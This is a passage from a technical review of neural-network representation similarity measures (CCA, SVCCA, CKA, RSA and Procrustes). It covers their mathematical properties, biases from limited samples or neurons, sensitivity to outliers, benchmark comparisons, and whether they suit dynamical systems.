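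Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the inner products and the correlations turns the score into the R² of a linear regression, which is the share of one network's variance that the other predicts. In the example this is 36/40 = 0.9, because Z predicts Y's large column perfectly and its small one not at all.

Morcos and colleagues tested projection weighting on artificial data with 200 units and 2,000 samples. Two networks shared some strong signal dimensions, and weaker independent noise filled the rest. As the share of signal dimensions fell, the plain mean increasingly underestimated what the networks had in common. SVCCA did better, and projection weighting was the most robust. The test favours methods that discount weak directions, because the noise was weak by design. Both methods would also discount a low-variance direction that a network used for something important.

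*How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (Google Research, 2018) compared two groups of five image classifiers, one trained on correct labels and the other on random labels, which a network can only memorise. In the later layers, networks trained on correct labels were more similar to one another than networks trained on random labels were. Two memorising networks differed from each other about as much as a memorising network differed from one trained on correct labels. The paper's proposed explanation is that there are many ways to memorise the training data but fewer ways to learn a solution that generalises.

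Wider networks were also more similar to one another than narrow ones were. Similarity scores can rise with width for purely statistical reasons, but that explanation is less likely here because Morcos and colleagues compared random subsets of 128 filters at every width.

*Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) replaces SVCCA's mean correlation with a sum of Fisher z-transformed correlations. The transform of a correlation ρ is ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which is about 1.5 for a correlation of 0.9 and 2.6 for 0.99. It has no upper limit, so a single correlation of exactly 1 would make the sum infinite. Correlations of exactly 1 appear automatically when there are too few samples.

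### When every network gets the same score

Kornblith and colleagues' objection to full linear invariance, that it makes a score uninformative when there are too few samples, rests on a short proof. Let X and Y be n × p matrices of rank n, which requires p ≥ n. Let s be a score for which s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z) for every invertible A and every third representation Z. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z). The proof constructs a map that turns X into Y:

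1. The n rows of X are linearly independent, so we can add p − n more rows to make an invertible p × p matrix X′.
2. We extend Y to an invertible matrix Y′ in the same way.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This is invertible, because it is a product of invertible matrices, and X′A = Y′.
4. The first n rows of that equation are XA = Y. Therefore s(Y, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z).

X could therefore come from a trained network and Y from a random number generator, and both would have the same similarity to Z.

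Centring lowers the limit by one. The rows of a centred matrix sum to zero, so its rank is at most n − 1 and the theorem does not apply directly. But we can leave out the last row of each matrix and find A from the other n − 1 rows. The same A also matches the last rows, because each is minus the sum of the others. The score is therefore uninformative once both matrices have rank n − 1, which is possible with only n − 1 units. With CCA, every correlation is then 1.

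CCA begins to fail well before this point. Centred columns lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions, so if p₁ + p₂ exceeds n − 1, the two networks' subspaces must overlap in at least p₁ + p₂ − (n − 1) dimensions. Each shared dimension gives a correlation of exactly 1. In the four-sample example, two planes in a three-dimensional space must share a line, so one of the correlations between Y and Z had to be 1 whichever columns we chose. With 1,000 images and 600 units per layer, at least 201 of the 600 correlations are 1.

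*Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) warns that these correlations carry no information about the true ones, and reduces each data set to its main components before applying CCA. SVCCA's first step does the same. The theorem does not apply to SVCCA because SVCCA is not fully invariant, but if keeping 99% of the variance still requires hundreds of directions, a thousand samples may not be enough.

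SVCCA also has numerical problems. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports that SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA gave unstable results on batches of data and sometimes failed to compute. This happened most often when the number of units was close to the number of samples in a batch. The study therefore left both measures out of several comparisons.

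The obvious remedy is to use more samples. But Kornblith and colleagues also found that CCA and SVCCA matched corresponding layers of convolutional networks poorly, while CKA matched them successfully.

### The score of two unrelated networks

Unrelated networks score above zero even when there are enough samples to avoid forced correlations of 1. CCA finds the weights that produce the highest correlations, and with many weights to adjust, some correlation will appear by chance.

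We can calculate the average size of this effect for the mean squared correlation. This score is the average, over the columns q of Q_X, of the squared length of the part of q that lies in Y's subspace. Suppose that Y is unrelated to X and that its rows are exchangeable, as independent and identically distributed rows are. Every ordering of Y's rows is then equally likely. Averaged over all orderings, Y's subspace covers each of the n − 1 available dimensions equally. Since it has p₂ dimensions, it contains on average a share p₂/(n − 1) of the squared length of q. The expected score is therefore

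p₂/(n − 1), or about p₂/n.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves a closely related result. If the rows are independent and the units are uncorrelated with variance 1, the squared covariances between two unrelated networks sum to p₁p₂/(n − 1) on average. Dividing by p₁ gives the same chance level.

For layers of 100 and 200 units and 1,000 samples, the mean squared correlation expected by chance is 200/999, or about 0.20. With 10,000 samples it is 0.02. The mean correlation expected by chance is higher, and could be as much as √0.20, or about 0.45, with 1,000 samples.

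Individual correlations can be even higher. When the numbers of units and samples are all large, the squared canonical correlations of unrelated data follow the Wachter distribution. For networks with 100 and 200 units and 1,000 samples, this distribution runs from 0.02 to 0.50, so the strongest canonical correlation between two unrelated networks will be about 0.71. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) gives a version of this result that does not require normally distributed data but does require all entries of the two matrices to be independent. Bykhovskaya and Gorin suggest treating squared correlations above the upper end of the distribution as evidence of a shared signal.

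Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level by shuffling instead. They reorder the rows of one network at random, compute the score, and repeat this 200 times. If τ is the level that only 5% of these scores exceed, the calibrated score for a raw score s is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, when τ = 0.45, a raw score of 0.50 becomes 0.09.

They applied this to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that networks become more alike as they grow, even when some process images and others text. The test used 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairs of models, and some models had eight times as many units as there were samples. Raw SVCCA scores rose with model size, but the trend disappeared after calibration. Greater width had raised the chance level, and deeper models had provided more pairs of layers from which to pick the highest score. The researchers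 removed this second bias by applying the same shuffle to all layers and picking the highest score again.

For unrelated networks, both the formula p₂/(n − 1) and the shuffling test are valid if the rows of at least one network's matrix are exchangeable. If both matrices contain trajectories, neither has exchangeable rows. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped or clustered samples need restricted shuffles that preserve the dependence between samples.

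## CKA: comparing centred similarity matrices

Like RSA, CKA starts by comparing the samples within each network, but it uses inner products or other measures of similarity instead of distances. It is unaffected by rotation, reflection and uniform scaling but sensitive to unequal stretching, as Kornblith and colleagues argued a similarity index should be. Unlike SVCCA, it needs no cut-off.

### From similarity matrices to HSIC

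Each network gets a similarity matrix. For the first network, the entry for samples i and j is K_ij = k(x_i, x_j), where x_i and x_j are rows of X and k is a kernel, a function that scores how alike two samples are. The matrix L does the same for Y. The simplest kernel is the linear one, which takes the inner product of the two rows, so that K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. For the square and the rectangle in the four-sample example, the entries are:

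| Pair of samples | Any sample with itself | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (network X) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| L (network Y) | 10 | 8 | −8 | −10 | −10 | −8 | 8 |

CKA then centres both matrices with H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. Multiplying by H on the left subtracts each column's mean, and multiplying on the right subtracts each row's mean. Centring changes nothing for a linear kernel, because the columns of X and Y already have mean zero, but other kernels need it. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/(2σ²)), is positive for every pair of samples, so any two uncentred RBF matrices would look partly alike. The kernel's width σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

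The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) multiplies the matching entries of the two centred matrices and adds up the products:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)².

In the example, the four diagonal entries contribute 2 × 10 each. Pairs 1–4 and 2–3 each appear twice in the matrix and contribute (−2) × (−10) each time. The total is 160, so HSIC is 160/9, or about 17.8.

Gretton and colleagues proposed HSIC in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. The independence in its name is between the activity of the two networks, not between samples. For a class of kernels that includes the RBF kernel, the true HSIC is zero only if the two sets of variables are independent. With a linear kernel, HSIC can be zero even when they are dependent. For example, if a unit in one network takes the values −1, 0 and 1 on three samples, and a unit in another network takes their squares,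 the second depends entirely on the first, but linear HSIC is zero. Estimates from few samples also tend to be too high, as Gröger and colleagues note, though an unbiased estimator exists.

### The same sum over pairs of units

With a linear kernel, comparing pairs of samples turns out to be the same as comparing pairs of units. To see this, write out the sum of products and change the order of summation, with x_ik for the activity of unit k on sample i:

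Σ_ij K_ij L_ij = Σ_ij (Σ_k x_ik x_jk)(Σ_l y_il y_jl) = Σ_kl (Σ_i x_ik y_il)².

The sum inside the last bracket is n − 1 times the covariance between unit k of X and unit l of Y. Linear HSIC is therefore the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in one network and every unit in the other, or ‖YᵀX‖²/(n − 1)². In the example, only two pairs of units covary. Their inner products are 12 (a with 3a) and 4 (b with b), so ‖YᵀX‖² is 144 + 16 = 160, as before.

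The identity also saves computation. For 50,000 images and two layers of 64 units each, it lets us use a 64 by 64 matrix instead of two matrices with 2.5 billion entries each.

### Normalising the score

HSIC depends on the overall strength of activity, since doubling Y multiplies linear HSIC by four. CKA removes this effect by dividing:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L)/√(HSIC(K, K) HSIC(L, L)).

CKA is the cosine similarity of the two centred matrices. With a linear kernel it equals ‖YᵀX‖²/(‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), which lies between 0 and 1. For the square and the rectangle it is 160/√(32 × 1312) = 160/204.9, or about 0.78, whereas their CCA score was perfect.

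Linear CKA is much older than its use on neural networks. Kornblith and colleagues note that it equals the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier published in 1976, and a congruence coefficient that Tucker described in 1951.

Writing linear CKA in terms of directions of activity shows how it differs from CCA. Let u_i be the i-th principal direction of X, as a list of n values with length 1, and let λ_i be the sum of squared activity along it. Let w_j and μ_j be the same for Y. Then

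CKA = Σ_ij λ_i μ_j ⟨u_i, w_j⟩² / (√(Σ_i λ_i²) √(Σ_j μ_j²)).

The mean squared canonical correlation is Σ_ij ⟨u_i, w_j⟩²/p₁. Linear CKA therefore resembles CCA with each match weighted by the variance it accounts for in both networks. Kornblith and colleagues also show that a regularised form of CCA connects the two. It gives each direction the weight λ/(λ + κ), where the analyst chooses the constant κ. When κ = 0, all directions count equally, as in CCA, and as κ grows, the weights become proportional to variance, as in CKA.

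The earlier pair of networks, one with columns 10a and b and the other with columns a and 10b, had a CCA score of 1 and an SVCCA score of 0. Their linear CKA is 3,200/160,016, or 0.02. This is close to the SVCCA score, but CKA doesn't discard any directions, so a small change in variance can't make the score jump.

### Centred RSA gives the same number

CKA and RSA grew up in different fields, and their usual versions give different numbers. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that they become identical if RSA uses squared Euclidean distances, centres the dissimilarity matrices and compares them by cosine similarity. The algebra is short. The squared distance between samples i and j is

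D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij.

The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column. Centring removes both, so HDH = −2HKH. The factor of −2 appears for both networks and cancels in the cosine.

In the example, the first row of distances in network X is 0, 4, 4, 8. Centring subtracts 4 and leaves −4, 0, 0, 4, which is −2 times the first row of K. For network Y, centring turns the first row, 0, 4, 36, 40, into −20, −16, 16, 20, which is −2 times the first row of L. The cosine is therefore 0.78 again, compared with 0.91 without centring.

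Centring matters most for networks that have little in common. Suppose two networks have one unit each, with the values 1, −1 and 0 on three samples in the first network and 1, 1 and −2 in the second. The units are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is zero. The squared distances between samples are 4, 1, 1 in the first network and 0, 9, 9 in the second, and their uncentred cosine is 18/54, or 1/3. Williams reports that no arrangement of three points in a plane can bring the uncentred score below 1/3. This is a reason to centre, although he leaves open whether centring is always desirable.

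The two methods often agree even without the extra step. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of how people's brains respond to scenes, CKA and ordinary RSA based on Pearson correlation gave alignment scores that correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. CKA gave relatively higher scores to a later visual region and lower ones to early visual cortex. The study attributes this to CKA's emphasis on a few dominant components.

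The equivalence extends to other kernels. With an RBF kernel, the corresponding squared distance is 2 − 2k(x_i, x_j), which rises with ordinary distance and then levels off. Williams notes that topological RSA transforms distances in much the same way. A small σ therefore emphasises which samples are close neighbours, but the score then needs more data to be stable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while CKA with an RBF kernel and σ = 0.2 needed 30,000.

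### Finding the corresponding layer

The main evidence for CKA in the 2019 paper is a layer-matching test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten 10-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another and counted a success if the two were at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so guessing among the remaining nine would succeed about 11% of the time.

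They repeated the test on the encoders of ten English-to-German translation models built on the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The samples were 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences. Each of the 12 sublayers has four points where activity can be recorded, so the table gives the range over those points.

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
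| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% | 89.1–98.1% |

On the convolutional networks, CKA found the right layer almost every time, while most of the CCA measures were close to chance. Changing SVCCA's cut-off did not help. Linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without the normalisation, found the right layer only 22.2% of the time, so the normalisation is essential. On the Transformers, however, every measure passed the test, and linear CKA was not consistently the best. The large gap therefore applies to one kind of network and doesn't establish that CKA is better in general.

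When Kornblith and colleagues made a convolutional network eight times as deep, its accuracy fell, and CKA showed that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. To check this, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity. The classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the later layers added little.

The layer-matching test assumes that layers at the same depth should be the most similar, which is reasonable for networks that differ only in their random initialisation. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks shared only about ten dimensions in the last hidden layer, the same as the number of image classes. A measure can do very well on the test by using a few such dimensions, and still miss differences in all the others.

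### One sample can decide the score

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove how linear CKA responds when part of a representation moves. Copy a centred representation, leave a share ρ of the samples where they are, and move the rest together by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

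(ρ/(1 − ρ)) × (‖m‖²/s) × √d.

Here m is the mean of the samples that stayed in place, and s is the average squared length of all samples in the original. The last factor contains the effective number of dimensions, d = (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i², which is 100 if the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions.

The theorem applies to a single outlier because, after centring, moving every other sample is equivalent to moving the outlier in the opposite direction. With 10,000 samples, d = 100 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the mean, the limit is about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 samples still match perfectly.

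CKA weights directions by variance, so the score starts to fall long before this limit. Suppose the original has a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, and one displaced sample accounts for half of the copy's total variance. The copy then has roughly the same 100 directions plus one more with a variance of 100. CKA is therefore about 100/(√100 × √(100 + 100²)), or 0.10.

Procrustes distance is less sensitive to the outlier. Its cosine form, the normalised Bures similarity, is the sum of the singular values of YᵀX divided by ‖X‖ ‖Y‖. Here it equals 100/(√100 × √200), or about 0.71. But it also falls almost to zero if the outlier moves far enough, so changing the measure doesn't remove the problem.

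Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect on a network trained on CIFAR-10. In its last hidden layer, they moved the samples of one class in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA between the original and altered versions fell to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier could still classify the samples in both with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image had the same effect, but the image had to move much farther.

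They also retrained a network to produce chosen CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. The original network's accuracy was 85.9%, and it was still 85.4% to 85.5% after they made all the layers look alike or all look different. They could also make the table of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot. In one retrained network, a group of samples from a single class had moved away from the rest, much as in the theorem, although the training objective did not require this.

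Davari and colleagues say that they do not mean to discredit CKA, and that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. Ordinary training does not optimize a network's CKA scores to form a chosen picture. But dominant samples do occur naturally. Davari and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues, who traced large blocks of seemingly similar layers in high-capacity networks to a few data points. Recomputing a surprising score without the samples farthest from the mean would therefore be sensible. The retraining result also shows why the classifier check in the depth experiment mattered, since high CKA between layers doesn't by itself show that the later ones are redundant.

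### Strong directions can hide missing information

A few strong directions can dominate the score even without outliers. If one network has columns 10a and b, and another has columns 10a and c, where c is uncorrelated with a and b, their linear CKA is 0.9999, even though each network makes a distinction the other lacks. In the photograph example, CKA would hardly change if the second network completely lost the day-night distinction (column b).

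Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested for this problem in BERT, a language model. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with those of lowest variance, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to label sentences as positive or negative from what remained. They judged when a similarity score had detected the deletions by comparing it with the score between two copies of BERT trained from different random starts.

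CKA passed this threshold only after 97% of the components were deleted. By then, the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Procrustes distance passed it with about 85% of the components deleted and the probe at 70% accuracy, and projection-weighted CCA with about 55% deleted and the probe at 75%.

Projection-weighted CCA failed a different test. It gave a larger distance between layer 7 of two networks trained from different random starts than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same network, so changing the random start affected the distance more than a large change in depth. CKA distinguished the layers much better. A measure that responds to weak directions also picks up random variation in them, so each measure failed the test on which the other did well.

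Ding and colleagues then tested more systematically whether larger differences in score went with larger differences in performance. The table gives some of the rank correlations for language models:

| What varied | Difference in performance | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Random start and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
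| Random seed in fine-tuning | Accuracy on unusual sentences | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Random seeds in both stages of training | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |

Procrustes was never far behind the best measure. None of the measures did well in the last test, so the choice of measure was not the only difficulty.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, asked how high a similarity score can go without the relevant information. They started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its score against recordings from monkeys. At each stage, they tested how well a classifier could read the task variables from the artificial data. In one of the five data sets, monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. CKA with these recordings came close to 1 while the classifier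 was still worse at identifying which of the two tasks applied from the artificial data than from the real recordings.

They derive the reason by replacing one principal component with noise of equal variance. CKA between the original and altered data is then approximately the other components' share of the sum of squared variances. The normalised Bures similarity is approximately their share of the sum of unsquared variances. If two components have variances of 9 and 1, replacing the weaker one lowers CKA to 81/82, or about 0.99, but lowers the Bures similarity to 0.90. On the dots data, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

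Cloos and colleagues also found that no single score counts as good on every data set. A Procrustes score above 0.5 indicated that most of the task information was present on one data set, but on another the threshold was 0.8. These thresholds come from artificial data built to maximise the score, and a network trained on the task would be less likely to reach a high score without encoding that information. But the sensitivity formulas apply to any data, so a CKA of 0.99 is weak evidence about anything encoded in low-variance directions.

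CKA can also be low for networks that contain exactly the same information. Yamins and Nayebi prove that linear CKA need not be high even when each network's activity is an exact affine function of the other's. Rescaling or duplicating a unit changes the weight of what it encodes in the similarity matrix. In the four-sample example, a network with nine identical copies of unit a and one unit b has the same similarity matrix as network Y, so duplication alone lowers CKA with X from 1 to 0.78. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, under their conditions, removing these arbitrary differences in scale and redundancy brings CKA to 1.

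### Few recorded neurons lower the score

Comparisons with brains are also biased because experiments record only a small share of the neurons in an area. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, show that this makes both CKA and CCA too low on average. With few neurons, the estimated directions of activity mix strong directions with weaker ones and no longer line up with those of the full population.

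If each recorded channel is a random mixture of the whole population, the CKA between N channels and that population is roughly 1/√(1 + d/N), where d is again the effective number of dimensions. With as many channels as effective dimensions, the score is about 0.71, whereas a perfect recording would score 1.

Kang and colleagues propose a correction that assumes the variances of successive directions fall off as a power law, estimates the rate from the recording, and uses it to infer how the full populations would align. The correction works only for the strongest directions, because the weaker ones are too mixed to recover. In recordings from primate visual cortex, they found that even moderate numbers of neurons led to severe underestimates. Their analysis also applies to centred RSA, because it is the same measure as CKA.

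### What CKA implies about readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show that CKA and CCA measure how well the best linear readouts from two networks agree, averaged over many possible tasks. Their result links CKA to what a later layer could use, whereas the functional tests might suggest that it describes only geometry.

Suppose a task is a list z of n target values, one per sample, drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. A crude readout weights each unit by its inner product with the target, so its predictions are XXᵀz = Kz for one network and Lz for the other. Over random tasks, the two sets of predictions have an average inner product of tr(KL) and average squared lengths of tr(K²) and tr(L²). Dividing tr(KL) by the square root of tr(K²)tr(L²) gives linear CKA.

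This gives the score a functional meaning that is compatible with the results of Ding et al. and Cloos et al., because two networks can agree on average over random tasks and still differ completely on the one task a researcher cares about. For a specific task, training a classifier on each representation is more informative.

### No measure wins everywhere

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), the broadest comparison so far, benchmarks 24 similarity measures on 14 network architectures and seven data sets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether similarity scores track differences in accuracy and in individual predictions. Three check whether the scores can separate groups of networks that learned from different labels, relied on different features, or trained on different amounts of altered data. The last checks whether similarity falls as layers get farther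 apart.

Linear CKA ranked first on language, eighth on vision and eleventh on graphs. RSA and SVCCA did not stand out in any of the three, while Procrustes was consistently in the top half. Jaccard similarity was the best overall on vision. It compares only which samples are nearest neighbours, and had received little attention before.

Results also varied between tests. One group of networks learned from data with an artificial shortcut that revealed the correct label, and other groups learned from data with less reliable shortcuts. For one image classifier, CKA, RSA and Procrustes all separated these groups perfectly, scoring 1.00, while SVCCA scored 0.55. For BERT, CKA scored 0.38 and the best measure only 0.64. Klabunde and colleagues computed these scores on inputs with random shortcuts. The success on images therefore fits the earlier finding that RSA can distinguish a shortcut network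 from an ordinary one once the shortcut no longer matches the categories.

Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a related measure, distance correlation, for language models, and neighbour-based measures for graphs. The rankings depend on the choice of tests, and all the tests except the layer test examine only the last hidden layer of networks trained to classify.

CKA ranked lowest on graphs, where the samples are connected nodes, such as papers that cite one another. A graph network computes each node's representation partly from those of its neighbours, so the rows of the activity matrix depend on one another. That dependence might explain the low rank, but graphs also differ from images and text in other ways. The benchmark contains no recurrent networks, although researchers use these measures on them. For example, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that both CKA and SVCCA grouped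 recurrent networks by architecture.

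## What assuming independent samples means

The formulas for RSA, SVCCA and CKA work on any two matrices with the same number of rows, including recordings of recurrent networks. The objection that Chen and colleagues raise to using them on dynamical systems has three premises:

1. RSA, SVCCA and CKA are correlation analyses.
2. Correlation analyses assume that the samples are independent.
3. In a dynamical system, past states lead to future ones, and this dependence is what defines the system.

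They conclude that the three measures rest on an assumption that dynamical systems violate.

The conclusion also assumes that the samples are successive states from the same run, but often they are not. Whether rows are independent depends as much on the experiment as on the network. A monkey's visual cortex is full of feedback connections, but Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed monkeys separate images and took one row per image. When Kornblith and colleagues compared Transformers, which have no recurrent loop, many of the rows were tokens from the same sentence and so shared a context.

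Other critics make a similar complaint without mentioning independence. Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*, write that most existing measures assume deterministic and static responses. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) describes CKA and Procrustes as treating dynamics as static traces. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, object that geometric measures compare the shapes of trajectories instead of the rules that generate them. These papers object to what the scores leave out, rather than claiming that the data break a statistical assumption.

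Premise 2 is ambiguous in the same way. We can calculate the correlation between the daily temperatures of two cities even though each day resembles the one before. The number correctly describes the two lists. Independence matters once we attach a standard error to it, or take it as evidence about other years. "Assuming independent samples" could mean at least four things:

- **Order:** the score stays the same if we reorder the samples.
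- **Estimation:** researchers treat the score as an estimate, from independent draws, of a value for a larger population.
- **Testing:** researchers judge the score by shuffling rows, which requires exchangeable samples.
- **Input and state:** researchers take each row to be the response to one input.

Only the statement about order is true of the formulas themselves. The other three concern how researchers collect the rows and interpret the score.

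### The order of the rows

Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying X by P on the left reorders its rows, and PᵀP = I. Suppose we reorder the rows of X and Y in the same way, replacing them with PX and PY. Column means don't depend on the order of the rows, so the matrices stay centred.

**CKA.** With a linear kernel, the score depends only on YᵀX, XᵀX and YᵀY. After the reordering, the first of these is

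(PY)ᵀ(PX) = YᵀPᵀPX = YᵀX,

and the same cancellation applies to the other two. With any other kernel, K becomes PKPᵀ and L becomes PLPᵀ. Since PᵀHP = H, the trace of KHLH doesn't change either.

If X has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then PX has the decomposition (PU)ΣVᵀ, with the same singular values, so SVCCA keeps the same number of directions. The orthonormal bases Q_X and Q_Y of these directions become PQ_X and PQ_Y. Their product is Q_XᵀPᵀPQ_Y = Q_XᵀQ_Y, so all canonical correlations stay the same.

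In RSA, the distance between two samples doesn't depend on where their rows are in the matrix. Reordering the samples moves each distance to the same new position in both dissimilarity matrices. Each distance is still paired with the same distance from the other matrix, so the correlation, rank correlation and cosine similarity between the two lists of distances don't change.

The proof does not involve probability, and it holds for both photographs and trajectories. Ignoring the order of exchangeable samples loses nothing, because the order contains no information. In a trajectory, however, the order shows which state leads to which. Reversing two recordings, or shuffling the time steps of both in the same way, would not change any of the three scores. CKA uses the inner product of each state with the next one, but it treats that product the same as the inner product of two states a hundred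 steps apart.

Linear CKA and SVCCA scores don't even depend on keeping the time steps separate. Their proofs use only PᵀP = I, so after centring we can multiply both matrices by any orthogonal matrix, including one that mixes rows, without changing the scores. For example, we could use a real-valued Fourier transform to replace the time steps with frequency components.

### Matching rows by time

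Chen and colleagues concede that these measures might still capture temporal dependence implicitly when they compare time-locked trajectories, which are recordings whose rows match by time step under the same input. This is possible because the proof applies only when both matrices are reordered in the same way. Reordering only one generally changes the score.

The square from the four-sample example shows the difference. Suppose two systems both visit its corners, X in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 and Y in the order 1, 4, 2, 3:

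| Time step | State of X | State of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

X moves around the edge of the square, while Y crosses the diagonal on its first and last moves. The columns of X are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). The columns of Y are (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). The second column is the same in both, and every other pair of columns is uncorrelated, so YᵀX has a single non-zero entry, which is 4. XᵀX and YᵀY both equal 4I, whose norm is √32. Linear CKA is therefore

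16/(√32 × √32) = 0.5.

If both systems follow the same order, CKA is 1, whether they both move around the edge or both jump across the diagonal. Time-locked CKA therefore detects that two systems move differently, but it doesn't show how either of them moves.

The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so SVCCA also gives 0.5. RSA with squared Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation gives −0.5. All of these values become 1 when the orders match.

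Y could visit the corners in 24 orders. Eight of them go around the edge, starting at any of the four corners and running in either direction. Each of these is a rotation or reflection of X's route and has a CKA of 1 with X. The other 16 orders all give 0.5. The average is 2/3, which is also the chance level p₂/(n − 1) for two units and four samples. A score of 0.5 is therefore below average for a random order, and we could conclude nothing from such a value with four real samples. The example only shows which differences in order can affect the score.

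Matching samples by time also requires the two systems' timing to be aligned. If we record one unit from each of two identical oscillators over a whole number of cycles, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two recordings. This equals cos²φ when one oscillator lags the other by an angle φ, so the score is 1 when they are in step, 0.5 when they are an eighth of a cycle apart and 0 when they are a quarter of a cycle apart. A shared input can fix the lag, but some systems have no input. Chen and colleagues give models of the resting brain as an example, and point out that their own method, which compares vector fields directly, doesn't need inputs.

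They cite *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* as evidence that time-locked comparison can work. It uses stochastic shape metrics, which extend Procrustes distance to noisy responses and don't explicitly account for time. In two examples, these metrics separated recurrent from external contributions to noisy dynamics. This supports the general point but only partly justifies the usual use of RSA, SVCCA and CKA, because the stochastic metrics can also compare how noisy responses vary around the average trajectory, which a matrix of averages doesn't show.

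### What the score estimates

A similarity score can describe two networks on a fixed set of inputs without estimating anything beyond them. Raghu and colleagues define a unit's representation as its responses to a finite set of inputs from a particular dataset. Under this definition, SVCCA compares two networks on those inputs alone, so the inputs don't have to be independent draws.

Researchers usually want to say more than that. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, define CKA for a whole population of stimuli. Let u and u′ be two stimuli drawn independently, and let k_X(u, u′) and k_Y(u, u′) be their centred similarities in the two networks. The population version of HSIC is the average product

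h(X, Y) = E[k_X(u, u′) k_Y(u, u′)],

and the population CKA is h(X, Y)/√(h(X, X) h(Y, Y)). The score from an activity matrix estimates this value by averaging over the pairs of stimuli in the experiment.

Assuming independent samples means treating each entry in a similarity matrix as a comparison between two independent draws. Of the n² entries, the n on the diagonal break this assumption because they compare a stimulus with itself, and they bias the estimate. The usual correction, by Song and colleagues, leaves them out. When the rows are time steps, the entries just off the diagonal compare a state with a near copy of itself. The correction keeps those entries, so it removes only part of the bias.

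Estimation doesn't require independent samples. Kornblith and colleagues cite a proof by Gretton and colleagues that the HSIC estimate approaches its population value at a rate of 1/√n. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton, 2014) cites a proof that the ordinary HSIC estimate also converges for certain dependent processes, and proves a similar theorem for a wider family of statistics. CKA is a ratio built from three HSIC values, so it converges whenever they do, provided neither value in the denominator tends to zero. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), a review of the underlying theory, therefore goes too far for estimation when it says that dependence measures of this kind work only for i.i.d. data, though it then lists extensions to time series.

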